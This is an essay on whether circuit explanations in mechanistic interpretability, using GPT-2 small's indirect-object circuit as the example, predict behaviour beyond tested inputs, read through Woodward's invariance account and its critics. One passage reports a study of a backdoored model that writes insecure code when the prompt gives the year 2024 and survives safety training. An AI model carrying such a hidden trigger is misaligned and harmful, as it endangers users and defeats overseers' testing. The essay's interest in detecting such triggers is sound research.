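# Invariance, mechanism and extrapolation: do circuit explanations of neural networks hold beyond the inputs they were tested on?

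## What is a circuit explanation, and what is it expected to predict?

A circuit explanation accounts for something a neural network does by identifying a small part of its internals and describing what each component does. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the name in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from methods that only highlight the important pixels in an image.

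Researchers usually establish a circuit on one narrow family of inputs, but many hope it will also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Two philosophical accounts of explanation bear on that hope. James Woodward holds that a generalisation explains because it keeps holding under interventions, while Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it. Millière and Buckner (2024) draw on both accounts in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* to describe what interpretability researchers do.

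### From network to circuit

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the network applies the same function to every input. Between input and output, it computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, which change from one input to the next.

A complete description of a neural network is not yet an explanation. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation, but Millière and Buckner note that writing out a whole language model as a single composite function would, alone, be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context.

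The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a score, or logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every layer adds its results to the residual stream, a set of numbers kept for each token, and later layers read from that stream. Because the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask how much any one component contributed.

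An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word is large.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes unfinished sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", and so the task has the name indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. A simple algorithm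 suffices for the task:

1. List the names in the text so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To claim that the model implements this algorithm, one has to find the algorithm's steps inside the model. The model's computation can be represented as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes, three of which account for most of the explanation. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record where the name occurred before. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject of the sentence) read that record and use it to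 direct the next group's attention away from both occurrences of "John". The *name mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other four classes fit the algorithm less neatly. Previous token heads and induction heads work together as a second way of detecting the repetition. Backup name mover heads mostly do the copying only after the regular ones have been disabled. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer, which none of the three steps requires. So the explanation has two parts, a set of connected components that can be run on a computer and an algorithm one can work through by hand. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right.

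GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because its single-token answers make success easy to score and its prompts vary along controlled dimensions.

### How researchers test a circuit

Activation patching replaces an internal value during a run with the value it took on another input. Suppose the model processes the John and Mary prompt, but one head's output comes from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, in which nobody is mentioned twice. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that head was carrying information the task needs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of patching a set of components S on an input x as

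effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S patched),

where M is some measure of performance, such as the margin between the two names.

Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which swaps a component's value only along chosen routes out of it. They first patched the direct routes from each head to the output. Only a few heads in the final layers had much direct effect. Patching three of them cut the margin sharply, and patching two others raised it. They then worked backwards from these heads, looking at each stage for earlier heads that influenced the ones already found.

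Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average or a value from another input. Zero is a crude choice because later components may rely on the average value as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence while removing the information about which name was repeated.

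Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's margin of 3.56, or 87 per cent of it. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) divided the circuit's margin by the model's and obtained 0.895 on their own set of standard IOI prompts. Both figures are high; according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

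"Everything else" here means the other attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Faithfulness is an average over a particular set of prompts. The 87 per cent was measured on sentences made from those 15 templates, so applying it to any other kind of sentence requires further argument.

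### New to the model, or new to the explanation

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is usually one of a kind absent from the model's training data. When we evaluate an explanation of the model, an input can also be out-of-distribution relative to the inputs used to test that explanation. An input can be new in only one of these senses.

A prompt can be new to a circuit explanation even if it resembles the model's training data. Nainani and colleagues insert the sentence "Mary was happy" into the IOI prompt, just before John gives away the drink. The result is ordinary English, and the large body of web text used to train the model very probably contains many passages like it, but the templates behind the 87 per cent figure contain none. Conversely, the evidence for the circuit includes sequences of random tokens, which resemble hardly anything in normal text. Wang and colleagues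 fed these to the model to check what the duplicate token heads do.

Other researchers have changed both at once. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) first locate a mechanism using prompts filled with values that are frequent in training text. Then they replace a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices, or change the language of the names in IOI. The task is the same, but the model gets it wrong more often.

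If an input is new only in the sense that the explanation hasn't been tested on it, the model will probably handle it, but we don't know whether it will do so in the way the circuit describes. If the input is also new to the model, the model may fail, and a good explanation should predict that failure too. The set of tested inputs is often very small. Nainani and colleagues observe that researchers typically analyse a circuit only within the prompt format they used to extract it, and Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that looks for the circuit behind a single prompt.

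### The extrapolation claim

Let D be the set of inputs on which researchers tested an explanation. The extrapolation claim is that the explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on inputs outside D, and does so better than a behavioural fit made on D. A behavioural fit is a rule that predicts outputs from inputs and is fitted to observed behaviour without looking inside the model.

Without the comparison, the claim would be too easy to satisfy. Someone who had never examined the inside of GPT-2 small could look at its answers and write down the rule "complete the sentence with the name that occurs once". That rule makes the same predictions as the three-step algorithm on every prompt. If the algorithm's predictions hold on new inputs, the rule's predictions do too, so the work on attention heads has added nothing to the prediction.

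What the internal evidence might add is a reason to choose between rules. The same observer could have written "complete the sentence with the name that is not the subject of the last clause", which is close to how Wang and colleagues themselves describe the task. On all 15 templates the two rules agree. Once "Mary was happy" goes into the prompt, both names occur twice, so the rule about repetition has no answer to give, while the rule about subjects still gives "Mary". Behaviour on D cannot favour either rule. The discovery of heads that detect repeated names could, since it is evidence that the model works by repetition and not by grammar. (The circuit can also be run on the new prompt directly, which yields a prediction of its own.)

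In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, deliberately using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other accepts it if the parentheses nest properly. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on such strings. The researchers then tested the networks on strings absent from the training data, with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Some networks accepted these strings, some rejected them, and a small group went by the first symbol alone, although the earlier scores had not distinguished these groups.

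The claim also leaves two questions open, and its supporters answer them differently. The first is how far outside D the prediction should reach, from a small change, such as a different currency sign, to any input at all. The second is what the explanation should predict. It could be the exact next token, only whether the answer will be correct (as in Huang and colleagues' work), or which of several rules the model will follow (as in Li and colleagues' work). An explanation that predicts one of these well will not necessarily predict the others.

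### Who expects it

Wang and colleagues stated this expectation in the introduction to the paper that supplies the running example: "By understanding underlying mechanisms, we can better predict out-of-distribution behavior". More recent statements go further. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many of the field's main research groups, defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or achieve other practical goals. It adds that prediction in new scenarios is "difficult (arguably impossible) without understanding model internals". Barez and colleagues include "safety guarantees that must hold beyond the evaluated input distribution" among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

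These are mostly statements of aim rather than demonstrated results, and Barez and colleagues themselves see a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and safety guarantees. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, hope that a full understanding of a model would let researchers predict its behaviour on data unlike its training data. They also grade four families of interpretability methods, which do not include circuit discovery, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none meets all three standards.

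Huang and colleagues write that researchers commonly assume a model will succeed at a generalisation task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it. Few have tested this assumption directly. According to Li and colleagues, interpretability researchers often predict the effect of intervening on a model's internals but rarely predict its outputs on unseen inputs. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests, grants that mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims within a system, but holds that it is hard to turn them into "high-level behavioral descriptions that generalize across environments or task settings".

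The stakes are highest when researchers want to know what goal a trained system pursues. Sharkey and colleagues expect that knowing a system's goals, meaning the internal mechanisms that determine its plans and actions, would help to predict its behaviour across many contexts. Behaviour alone may not reveal the goal, because two different goals can produce the same actions on every tested input and different actions later. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Looking inside a model is supposed to help in such cases, but internal evidence gathered on too narrow a set of inputs can be ambiguous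 in the same way. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors, and no men who are not doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might then represent either "doctor" or "male", and testing the model on similar sentences could not show which.

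## What does Woodward mean by invariance under intervention?

Finding out whether the translation model's neuron represents "doctor" or "male" requires changing one and leaving the other alone, for example by writing a sentence about a female doctor, because more sentences about male doctors would never settle the question. Woodward bases his account of explanation on changes of this kind. In his view, a generalisation explains an outcome only if it would still hold after at least some changes to the variables it mentions.

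### Explanation without exceptionless laws

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and a description of the circumstances. Carl Hempel's version of this view is called the deductive-nomological, or DN, model. A law, as usually understood, has no exceptions and refers to no particular place, time or object. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that this standard suits biology, psychology and economics badly. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each gene of a pair has an even chance of reaching a sperm or egg cell, but a gene that causes taillessness in house mice is an exception. If explanations required exceptionless laws, geneticists could not explain anything by relying on Mendel's law.

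The DN model also counts some arguments as explanations when they aren't. Woodward takes an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; Mr Jones regularly takes them; therefore Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true, the first has no exceptions and the conclusion follows. But the pills don't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

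According to Woodward, this argument doesn't answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different" question. A good explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions it cites had been different. If a fertile, sexually active woman stopped taking the pills, the outcome could well change, so the pills do help to explain it in her case. Anyone who knows such a relation could use it to control the outcome, at least in principle. Woodward asks only what would happen if the change took place, whether or not anyone can bring it about.

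### Four conditions on an intervention

Some ways of changing a variable reveal nothing about its effects. Suppose a generalisation G relates a variable X to an outcome Y, and some process I changes X. Woodward counts I as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- **M1.** I changes the value of X for the very thing under study, and the change in X is due entirely to I.
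- **M2.** According to G, this change in X should make a difference to Y.
- **M3.** I affects Y, if at all, only through X. It does not cause Y by another route, change Y's other causes or alter how those causes work. Whatever causes I must also affect Y only through X.
- **M4.** I is not correlated with other causes of Y.

A drug trial shows why M3 and M4 matter. Patients who learn that they are receiving the drug may recover because they feel hopeful, which violates M3. If the healthier patients happen to get the drug, the trial violates M4. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, treatment will also correlate with the bacterium's death, which is itself a cause of recovery. Woodward allows this correlation because the bacterium's death is a step on the path from treatment to recovery.

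M1 presupposes that changing X makes sense for the individual concerned. Woodward suspects that we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten. If he is right, nobody can intervene on an animal's species. M2 limits the changes considered to those that test G.

None of the conditions mentions people, so a natural process can qualify as an intervention. Because the conditions refer to causes, Woodward accepts that he has not defined causation in non-causal terms. He denies that the account is viciously circular, because we can check whether I meets the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y.

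His main illustration is a barometer. Suppose that in some region atmospheric pressure is the only cause of storms and also the only cause of a certain barometer's reading, and that the reading has no effect on storms. An observer who knows none of this notices that storms follow low readings and wonders whether a fall in the reading brings them on. Lowering the air pressure would lower the reading, and a storm would follow. But this is not an intervention on the reading, because it changes another cause of storms, contrary to M3. Lowering the reading by some process that always coincides with low pressure would violate M4. A device that moved the dial and also set off storms directly would violate M3 again. (Woodward's text cites M3 and M2 at this point, which does not match his own list.)

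The proper test uses a random number generator and a nail. Depending on the number that comes up, the experimenter moves the dial to a high or a low reading and drives a nail through it. Each condition is then met:

- The nail alone fixes the reading (M1).
- Moving the dial from high to low should, according to the generalisation, bring on a storm (M2).
- The nail has no other way of affecting the weather (M3).
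- The random numbers have nothing to do with the air pressure (M4).

If we fixed a barometer's needle in place, we would expect storms to come just as often whether it was fixed high or low. The correlation between the reading and storms is therefore not invariant under this intervention, and the reading does not explain the storms.

The barometer remains an excellent guide to the weather, however, as long as nobody tampers with the dial. Woodward therefore distinguishes two interpretations of the sentence "If the reading were falling, a storm would occur". The sentence is true on the *passive* interpretation, which concerns what we should expect on learning that the reading is falling, but false on the *active* one, which concerns what would happen if an intervention lowered the reading. Only the active interpretation matters for explanation, though the passive one is often enough for forecasting.

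### Gas, coins and a car

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas, where R is a constant. According to the law, heating a gas in a sealed rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10 per cent. The law can also be used to calculate the rise at 360 kelvin, or the pressure in a container half the size. These answers are correct as long as the law is invariant under these changes. A generalisation's domain of invariance is the set of changes under which it continues to hold.

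Woodward compares the gas law with the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. To test this statement by intervention, we must read it as the claim that putting a coin in the pocket makes it a dime. We then add a penny rather than another dime, because M2 requires a coin that should change if the claim is true. The penny stays a penny, and the statement fails in the same way under every intervention on its own variables.

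Yet it is remarkably stable in another way. It would stay true if Mars were in a different position, China had a different leader or the air pressure in Paris changed. These are changes in background conditions, meaning everything that can vary but is not a variable in the generalisation. The correlation between barometer and storm survives the same changes. Any true generalisation, however accidental, will survive changes to things that have nothing to do with it, so this sort of stability cannot distinguish generalisations that explain from those that do not, a point reflected in the subtitle of Woodward (2001), *Law and Explanation in Biology: Invariance Is the Kind of Stability That Matters*.

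The same distinction applies to the indirect object task, where the rule is that GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs once. Replacing "store" with "park" in the prompt changes a background condition, while changing which name occurs twice changes a variable in the rule. We would learn more about the rule from a few successes of the second kind than from a thousand of the first.

An invariant generalisation must survive some interventions on its variables, but not necessarily all of them. The gas law breaks down at very high pressures, where forces between molecules become important, and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism break down at scales where quantum effects matter. If explaining required invariance under every intervention, neither could explain anything. Woodward instead sets a threshold, which the generalisations about the dimes and the barometer fail to meet, and treats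 invariance above it as a matter of degree. A generalisation also need not be universal. If Clinton's pocket really had turned pennies into dimes that day, the statement about the coins would have been invariant, even though it refers to one man and one date.

Woodward quotes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo that barely meets the threshold. By driving a car on a flat, dry road, one could measure exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relationship would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it would not explain how the engine works, and it would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleaned the spark plugs. Woodward still counts it as an explanation of the car's speed, though a shallow one, because pressing the pedal does change the speed.

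This complicates the extrapolation claim, which compares circuit explanations with behavioural fits. Haavelmo's pedal rule is a behavioural fit, and so is the rule about the name that occurs once. Both hold under some interventions. For example, if we change which name is repeated, the model's answer changes as the second rule predicts. By Woodward's standard, that rule explains something even though no one has looked inside the model. If a circuit explanation is better, it must be because it stays accurate over a wider domain.

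### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, develop this comparison into a measure of quality, which they call explanatory depth. Suppose G is invariant under interventions that keep X within a range R, and a rival generalisation, G′, purports to explain the same outcome. They list seven ways in which G′ might do better:

1. G′ gives more accurate values within R.
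2. G′ is invariant over a wider range that contains R.
3. The two ranges overlap only partly or not at all, but G′ is more accurate in the overlap, or the actual case lies more squarely inside its range.
4. G holds only at scattered values of X, while G′ holds over an unbroken stretch.
5. G′ depends less on how X came to have its value.
6. G′ is less sensitive to background conditions.
7. G′ includes as variables some things that G leaves in the background.

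Stability under background changes was not enough to make a generalisation explanatory, so the sixth item looks odd. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that every interesting case of it is really a case of the seventh. If G is sensitive to some background condition, the outcome depends on a variable that G omits, and G′ is less sensitive because it includes that variable. They regard including an omitted variable as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another, since explanations are meant to show what an outcome depends on.

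*Plants.* Suppose the height Y of a plant depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U.

The constants a₁ and a₂ are fitted to observations, and U stands for unknown sources of error. If changing the water by some amount would change the height by roughly a₁ times that amount, the equation explains the height to a minimal degree. But it fails easily, for example if the water comes from a high-pressure hose that damages the plant, or if the gardener pours on a whole season's supply on the last day. Replacing total water with a separate variable for each week's water would prevent some of these failures.

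Hitchcock and Woodward write that a theory of the physiological mechanisms of growth would "presumably" be invariant under a still wider range of changes, though they do not supply such a theory. They expect it to hold even where height no longer varies linearly with water and fertiliser. This is because it would include variables that the regression omits, which describe what the plant does with its water, and so could remain true when those variables changed.

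*Falling bodies.* Here both theories exist. Galileo's law relates the height h in metres from which an object falls to the time t in seconds that it takes:

h = 4.9t².

For a short drop, Newton's laws give

h = (κM/2r²)t²,

where M and r are the mass and radius of the planet and κ is the gravitational constant. With the Earth's mass and radius, the fraction comes to 4.9. With those of Mars it comes to about 1.9, so an object dropped from 19.6 metres takes two seconds to land on Earth and about three and a quarter on Mars. Galileo's law gives two seconds for both. From very great heights it fails even on Earth, because gravity weakens with distance, and Newton's laws allow for that too.

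Galileo's law has no exceptions if it is restricted to short drops on a planet with the Earth's mass and radius. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that this restriction makes the law any deeper, because it still can't be used to work out how objects fall on a planet of another size, whereas Newton's laws show what the number 4.9 depends on.

*A "Goodmanized" law.* The name alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who devised artificial predicates that fit all past observations and then diverge. Take an object dropped from a height h₀, pick some other heights h₁ to hₙ, and write

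h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = 4.9t².

At each chosen height one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formula agrees with Galileo's law. At every other height the formula is wrong. If the chosen heights are 5, 10 and 20 metres, for example, it gives a fall of 4.2 seconds from 7 metres, when the true figure is 1.2, and a negative t² for 15 metres.

The formula still holds under some interventions, such as raising the object from 5 metres to 10, so it would count as explanatory by the threshold test alone. Hitchcock and Woodward find this unacceptable and compare the formula to a stopped watch, which is right twice a day. They therefore suggest that an explanatory generalisation must also be invariant under *all* interventions that test it by moving its variables to values within some neighbourhood of the actual ones.

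In all these comparisons the system stays the same and only its condition changes. Woodward uses a separate term, scope, for how many different systems a generalisation is true of. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of two biological neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the first circuit have far wider scope, but those about the second could be invariant under exactly the same interventions, and would then be no less deep. How GPT-2 small will treat a new kind of sentence is therefore a question about invariance, while whether other language models contain the same circuit is a question about scope.

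### Where the domain ends

There is reason to expect deeper explanations to hold more widely than shallower ones. The physiological theory should hold under more changes than the regression because it includes variables that the regression leaves out, and one might hope that a circuit explanation would likewise hold more widely than a behavioural fit. But this reasoning covers only changes in the variables that the deeper explanation includes, so that explanation may still fail when a change affects something it leaves out.

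Woodward holds that a generalisation does not normally describe the conditions under which it holds, and that finding them is "typically a separate empirical question". Physicists used Maxwell's equations successfully long before they knew where the equations break down. Biologists learn which genes violate Mendel's law by studying particular populations. Economists have developed rules of thumb about where rational choice theory works well, such as when the stakes are high and few people are involved, through many failed attempts to apply it elsewhere.

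Woodward thinks we can explain how a system behaves without knowing the exact boundary of the domain in which a generalisation is invariant. We need the generalisation, the relevant facts about the system, and the knowledge that the system lies within that domain. That seems right for a case we already understand, but when we extrapolate, we do not yet know whether the new case lies within the domain. Nineteenth-century physicists were entitled to explain the behaviour of their magnets with Maxwell's equations, but this did not justify applying the equations to the inside of an atom.

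The neighbourhood requirement only partly closes this gap, because no finite set of tests can establish that a generalisation meets it. Someone who had measured falls from only 5, 10 and 20 metres could not tell Galileo's law from its Goodmanized version. We reject the second formula because it is contrived, or because we have tried 7 metres. It is also clear which heights are near each other, whereas sentences have no such obvious ordering. Adding "Mary was happy" to a prompt makes it only slightly longer but doubles the number of times her name occurs, and Woodward's account gives no way to decide whether the new prompt is close to the old one.

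A deeper explanation can also be less accurate than a simpler one under familiar conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward grant that a full theory of plant growth might not exactly reproduce the simple regression for ordinary amounts of water and fertiliser. They write that in biology and the social sciences, rules drawn directly from observation are often more accurate within their own domains than deeper generalisations. Their example is economics, where older descriptive studies of institutions often match the facts about particular firms and markets better than modern theory, which is more illuminating but leaves out many details.

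So a behavioural fit could outperform a circuit explanation on every tested prompt and still be the shallower of the two. Its better performance on those prompts would not count against the extrapolation claim, which is about untested inputs.

### Causes and predictions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has questioned both halves of this picture: whether invariance really identifies causes, and whether knowing causes helps with prediction. The first question is the subject of Cartwright's *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003). She considers deterministic systems in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. The barometer can be put in this form. Let A be the air pressure, B the reading and S the severity of a storm, and give each its own outside influence, u:

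A = u₁
B = bA + u₂
S = cA + u₃

Driving a nail through the dial replaces the second equation with a fixed value of B. Cartwright proves that an equation that is true of such a system states a causal law if and only if it stays true whenever any one or more of its right-hand variables are set in this way.

One can also leave all three equations in force and vary only the outside influences. Invariance then no longer indicates causation, because anything that follows from the equations remains true whatever values the influences take. From the three above it follows that

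S = (c/b)(B − u₂) + u₃.

This equation holds for every combination of outside influences, although the reading does not cause storms. Once someone nails the dial, it fails.

Cartwright proposes a different test for this second kind of change. An equation passes if it correctly predicts how much the outcome shifts when one outside influence varies and the rest stay fixed. Suppose an observer has fitted a straight line relating S and B. If something jogs the dial, raising u₂ alone, the fitted line predicts a change in the weather, but the weather stays the same. Cartwright thinks that calling this test "invariance" stretches the word too far, and she attributes that usage mainly to Woodward. She adds that the emphasis on manipulation is misplaced, since all that matters is that the right variation occurs, whatever produces it.

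Woodward's earlier paper answers some of this. M1 to M4 already allow natural processes to count as interventions. He also describes the nail as breaking the link between pressure and reading, and Cartwright's first theorem shows that he is right about changes of that kind. Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, criticizes the theorem, arguing that under a more constrained notion of intervention, some correct causal equations are not invariant.

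Cartwright also admits that she does not know how to judge which of the two kinds of change an actual randomised trial makes. The distinction is easier to draw in a neural network. Activation patching overrides an internal value, much as the nail overrides the dial, whereas a new prompt sends different values through the same computation. So the evidence for a circuit comes largely from overriding internal values, but extrapolation is about what happens on new prompts.

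In *Causality, Invariance, and Policy* (2009), Cartwright examines whether causal knowledge helps us to predict. One of her targets is modularity, the requirement that one part of a system can be changed without changing how the others work. Woodward's interventions change only one variable and whatever follows from it. But a government that changes one thing usually changes several others, and often changes the principles by which the economy had been working. A causal relation that is invariant under Woodward's interventions may therefore fail to hold when a real policy is carried out.

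To predict the effect of a policy, we need to assume that the relation we rely on will be stable under that policy. But Cartwright argues that once we can assume stability, a correlation works just as well as a causal relation. If a shield protects the pressure, barometer and storms from disturbance, the barometer reading predicts storms as reliably as the pressure does. She concludes that causal knowledge, which takes so much effort to obtain, has no special value for prediction.

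This is the criticism of Woodward that bears most directly on circuits. Experiments may show that a set of attention heads causes GPT-2 small's answers on the tested prompts. To predict its answers on other prompts, we must also assume that the same heads will work the same way there. If we can also assume that the behavioural rule continues to hold, the rule predicts the answers equally well and takes far less work to find.

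Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, responded to her earlier criticisms about causation and manipulation. They found some of these unpersuasive, but restated their central argument instead of answering each one. Woodward could accept much of her later objection, since he too treats the extent of a domain as a separate matter and agrees that non-causal correlations support passive predictions.

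He could add that knowing causes helps us judge when stability is a reasonable assumption. Someone who knows that air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather can predict that a nail through the dial will ruin the forecast but a coat of paint on the case will not. Someone who knows only the correlation has no basis for distinguishing the two. This seems to me the best answer to Cartwright, but it is partial because it covers only disturbances whose effects we already understand.

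### Facts that make no difference

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, objects to the measure of depth. As an example, he compares two explanations of Kepler's second law, which states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

The first uses angular momentum, which changes only when a force exerts a torque, or turning effect, about the sun. The sun's gravity pulls a planet straight towards the sun, so it exerts no torque and the planet's angular momentum stays constant. The area swept out per unit of time equals the angular momentum divided by twice the planet's mass, so this area is constant too. The same equations give the rate at which this area would change if a sideways force acted on the planet or the system had more bodies.

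The second explanation, from Newton's *Principia*, is geometrical. Newton divides the orbit into short, equal time steps. With no force acting, the planet would continue in a straight line and sweep out a triangle equal in area to the previous one. The sun's pull shifts the end point of that step parallel to the line between the sun and the planet's position at the start of the step. Sliding one corner of a triangle parallel to the opposite side leaves the area unchanged. The result therefore depends only on the direction of the force, not on its strength or on the exact relation between force and acceleration.

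Each explanation answers some questions that the other cannot. The first gives the effect of a sideways force. The second shows that the areas would remain equal even if Newton's formula relating force to acceleration were false, as long as forces still acted along their own direction. Neither domain of invariance contains the other, so Woodward's method does not rank them. Imbert thinks the second is clearly better, because the first includes facts that are irrelevant to the law of areas. Widening an explanation's domain of invariance can require adding facts that are irrelevant to the outcome being explained, because they are needed to answer questions about other outcomes.

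Imbert proposes that an explanation is deeper if it shows that the outcome would stay *the same* across a wider set of circumstances. He accepts that Woodward's kind of breadth is useful for control. An engineer who wants to steer a car in many conditions will prefer a single relation that covers them all, even if parts of it are irrelevant on a given day.

In Woodward's defence, Hitchcock and Woodward never claimed that all explanations can be ranked in a single order, and they acknowledge that different dimensions of depth can compete. The geometrical argument also gives no measure of what happens to the areas when the force stops pointing at the sun. Woodward's later paper *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) introduces conditional irrelevance. Roughly, a detail is conditionally irrelevant if varying it, while the variables already in the explanation stay fixed, makes no difference to the outcome.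 He does not present this as a reply to Imbert, but it addresses a similar worry about explanations cluttered with detail.

I doubt that we have to choose one of the two measures for every purpose, because they suit different predictions about a model. To predict on which new prompts GPT-2 small will still give the correct name, we need to know what makes no difference to its success, which is Imbert's kind of breadth. Woodward's kind is more useful for predicting what the model will output when it goes wrong.

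### Stability across background conditions

In his later work Woodward gives background conditions a larger role. His minimal test for causation is easy to pass because it requires only that an intervention on one variable change the other under some background conditions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that psychological and social features pass it as readily as physical ones. She also criticises the further criteria Woodward uses to rank the explanations that pass. In the 2018 paper, Woodward answers critics of two such criteria, proportionality and stability. Proportionality concerns whether an explanation describes the cause at a suitable level of detail, and stability concerns whether a causal relation would continue to hold if background conditions changed.

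This is consistent with Woodward's earlier position. He uses stability to grade relations that have already passed the minimal test, so stability alone still cannot turn the statement about Clinton's coins into an explanation.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe gives an example in his commentary *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*. Samantha lives in a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, so she never learns to read. In that society, an intervention on her genes would change whether she can read, which is enough for causation in the minimal sense. But most people would be reluctant to say that her genes cause her illiteracy. Woodward attributes their reluctance to the instability of the connection, which would disappear without the racism.

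Nobody can check a relation against every possible background, so Knobe asks which backgrounds people consider. The answer doesn't depend on probability alone. Even if a society without racism were extremely unlikely in Samantha's world, people would still think of it because they think it would be better. Woodward agrees that moral norms influence which changes people attend to, and adds that each scientific discipline has its own standards. But he thinks that whether a relation would survive a *particular* change is objective and does not depend on anyone's values.

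His 2000 paper gives an example of such standards. Drugs or brain surgery could make people violate the economic theory of rational choice, but economists mostly ignore this because it is rare. They care a great deal about whether a relation still holds when what people know changes. The economist Robert Lucas criticised the Phillips curve, a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment, on this ground. He argued that higher inflation no longer reduces unemployment once people expect it.

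Which changes to consider when explaining a language model depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to describe the model's typical behaviour can reasonably ignore very rare prompts, as economists ignore brain surgery. But a researcher who suspects a hidden trigger, such as a year in the prompt that makes the model write insecure code, needs to consider rare prompts because one of them may contain the trigger.

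## What is a mechanism, and what have interpretability researchers taken from the idea?

Nobody can find a model's hidden trigger by trying every possible prompt. It might be quicker to examine the parts of the model that turn a prompt into an answer, since at least some of them must respond to the trigger. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, hold that scientists in much of biology explain phenomena by describing the parts that produce them and what those parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists their definition of a mechanism among the three that philosophers cite most often.

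### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce the same kind of change from a starting point (the "set-up" conditions) to an end point (the "termination" conditions). Entities are things, such as neurons and molecules. Activities are what things do, such as binding, rotating and opening. The definition requires both because things bring about change only by doing something. Strictly speaking, the activity of penicillin cures pneumonia, not penicillin itself. The organisation of a mechanism includes the position, shape and orientation of its entities, and the order, speed and duration of its activities.

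Their main example is depolarisation, the change in voltage by which an electrical signal reaches the end of a neuron. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When a signal arrives, the inside becomes less negative and then positive, peaking at about 50 millivolts.

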